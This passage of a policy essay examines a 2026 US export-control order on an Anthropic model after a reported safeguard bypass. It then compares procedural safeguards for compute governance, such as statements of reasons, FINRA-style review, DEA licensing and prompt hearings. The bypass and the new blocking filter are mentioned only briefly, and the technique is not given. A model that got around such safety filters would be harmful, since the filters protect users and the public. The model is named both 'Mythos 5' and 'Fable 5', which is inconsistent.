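Anthropic said that the bypass revealed only minor vulnerabilities. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it reported that every model it tested, including several weaker ones, could reproduce the single attack demonstration in Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris, a security expert, told Axios that the government's response went well beyond what the report justified. However, Anthropic had chosen to show her the report, and it has an interest in minimising the problem. An independent assessment before or soon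 after the order could have settled much of this dispute.

### How did the dispute end?

On 26 June, Commerce let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It withdrew all the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though the filter also blocks more harmless requests. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic also promised to find and deal with security problems on its own initiative, tell officials about malicious use, and contribute to standards for later models.

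The order was an export control, and Commerce justified it by the risk that the models would reach foreign military-intelligence services. In practice, officials used it to get a developer to strengthen a safeguard. A safety regulator might have demanded the same thing, but most safety laws would have required the regulator to state a standard and defend its decision in court.

Other companies still couldn't tell what would trigger the next order. An official told Axios that any model as capable as Mythos would have to go through the administration. Someone familiar with the matter called this "a de-facto licensing regime". On 26 June, another developer limited the release of its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request, according to Mayer Brown.

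No court ruled on the order. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court on 23 June to cancel it. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) reports that Legion, which the firm represented, dropped the case after access returned. An order can therefore cause most of its harm and end before a judge considers whether it was lawful.

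Customers' contracts may not protect them much either. Solicitors Journal (2026) explains that AI companies' standard terms often excuse them from providing a service when a government order prevents it, but still require the customer to pay. A similar clause in a cloud contract could make a developer pay for compute that the government had told the cloud provider to withhold.

A developer would be in a still weaker position if BIS sent the letter to its supplier. The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips gives BIS a new power of this kind. WilmerHale explains that BIS can tell individual companies that they need a licence to export specified items to certain people or destinations. Such a letter could stop a foreign data centre's chip order without the data centre ever seeing it.

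### Would written reasons and an appeal help?

The EU's Digital Services Act sets out a procedure that a compute law could copy. A company that hosts information must explain its rules clearly and apply them fairly. If it removes a customer's content or suspends an account because of illegal material or a breach of its terms, it must generally send the customer a statement of reasons. The statement must give the facts, the rule the customer broke and the ways to challenge the decision.

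Larger online platforms must also give users at least six months to complain, free of charge, and can't rely on software alone to decide those complaints. Users can then take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator, but that body's decisions aren't binding. These appeal rights apply to services such as social networks, not to cloud companies that rent out chips.

For compute, a useful notice might say that a developer's certificate expired on 1 March, that the provider will stop any run above a stated size on 8 March, and that a renewed certificate will restore service. The developer would then know what to fix, and the provider would find it harder to invent a different reason later. Appeals would have to be decided within days, since the chips might otherwise sit idle for months. The decisions would also need to be binding, because a provider that wanted to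 hurt a rival could ignore advice.

This remedy suits voluntary and contractual schemes because providers can adopt it without a government licence. But the reasons they give can become standard phrases, and a developer would learn almost nothing from a notice stating only that a run "presents unacceptable risk".

### Could a private body make the decisions?

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that oversees more than 3,000 US securities firms. It can fine or expel a firm, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must approve most of its rules and can overturn its decisions. A normal disciplinary case works as follows:

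1. FINRA sends the firm specific charges.
2. A panel hears both sides and gives a written decision.
3. The firm can appeal to a second panel within FINRA.
4. It can then appeal to the SEC, which reviews the evidence itself.
5. A federal appeals court can review the SEC's decision.

A similar body for compute could investigate complaints against providers as well as developers. Congress would have to create a public supervisor for it. Without one, the body would be a group of competitors deciding whom to exclude, and would face the antitrust problems that the New York Stock Exchange had in *Silver*.

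The supervisor must also be able to act in time. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the D.C. Circuit temporarily stopped FINRA from expelling a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court thought expulsion would probably put the firm out of business, and that a private body probably couldn't expel a firm without government review first. Losing all access to compute could do as much damage to a frontier developer.

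### What if the provider only checks a public licence?

Drug wholesalers already work this way. They can sell opioids and other controlled drugs only to pharmacies, hospitals and others registered with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). Before cancelling a registration, the DEA must normally explain why and give the holder at least 30 days' notice of a hearing. If it finds an imminent danger to public health or safety, it can suspend the registration immediately, and the holder can challenge the suspension in court.

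The main advantage for a developer is that it can argue with the agency that made the decision. The Administrative Procedure Act would apply if Congress passed a separate AI safety law without copying the exemption for export controls. The agency would then have to justify refusing a certificate, and a court could overturn the refusal if it was arbitrary. The provider would have little room to favour itself or a partner.

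A licence check has limits, however. State and local governments accused the three largest US drug wholesalers of shipping huge amounts of opioids to registered pharmacies despite obvious warning signs. In 2022, the wholesalers finalised a settlement worth up to $21 billion without admitting wrongdoing. The law requires wholesalers to check registrations and report suspicious orders. A compute law could require similar reports from providers without letting them decide cases themselves.

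Rozenshtein also wants Congress to create a licensing system with meaningful standards and a defined process. Days before the June order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

### Would a fair procedure be too slow?

Critics can object that legal review is too slow to stop a dangerous training run. The run in the earlier example takes 29 days, so it would finish before the DEA's 30-day notice period ended. If a developer could keep training through several appeals, the licence would be almost useless.

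The government can act first and hold the hearing soon afterwards. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York had suspended a racehorse trainer for 15 days after a drug test on one of his horses. The Supreme Court allowed the state to suspend him before a hearing, but held that it had to offer a prompt one afterwards, because otherwise he might serve the whole suspension before anyone heard his case.

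For compute, a regulator could order an immediate pause if it had specific evidence of serious danger, then give written reasons within a day and hold a hearing within a week. At the hypothetical price used earlier, $2 per chip per hour, a one-week pause would cost the developer of a 100,000-chip run $33.6 million, compared with $86.4 million for an 18-day pause. The developer could keep the latest copy of its model and resume from there if it won the hearing. Secret evidence would still be a problem, but the regulator could at least disclose the unclassified part, as *Ralls* requires.

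Slow regulators can also harm careful developers. The Administrative Procedure Act partly addresses this by keeping many existing licences valid while an agency considers a timely renewal request. That would protect a developer continuing work the regulator had already approved, but a developer seeking its first certificate for a much larger run would still have to wait. The law could set a deadline for the decision and let the developer ask a court to enforce it.

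### Who might capture the regulator?

Large developers could press for requirements that only they can afford. Sacks has accused Anthropic of using fear of AI to do this. Anthropic says strong rules should apply equally to all frontier developers, but a company with hundreds of lawyers and safety researchers can meet the same rule more easily than a new rival can. If the rules applied only above a high compute threshold, most small companies would be exempt, but a start-up about to catch up with the leaders would not.

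Cloud company employees might dominate the committees of a FINRA-style body because they would know the most about the machines. FINRA's board has more public members than industry members, which helps, but the public members still depend partly on industry for information.

A government agency is also open to political capture. The Trump administration had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models months before the June order, after a dispute over their military use. Sacks denied that the June order was connected to that dispute. With no written standard and no court decision, outsiders have little basis for judging whether he was right. An AI safety law could make favouritism easier to detect by requiring the regulator to publish its criteria and decisions, with trade secrets removed, so that a rejected developer could compare its treatment with a competitor's.
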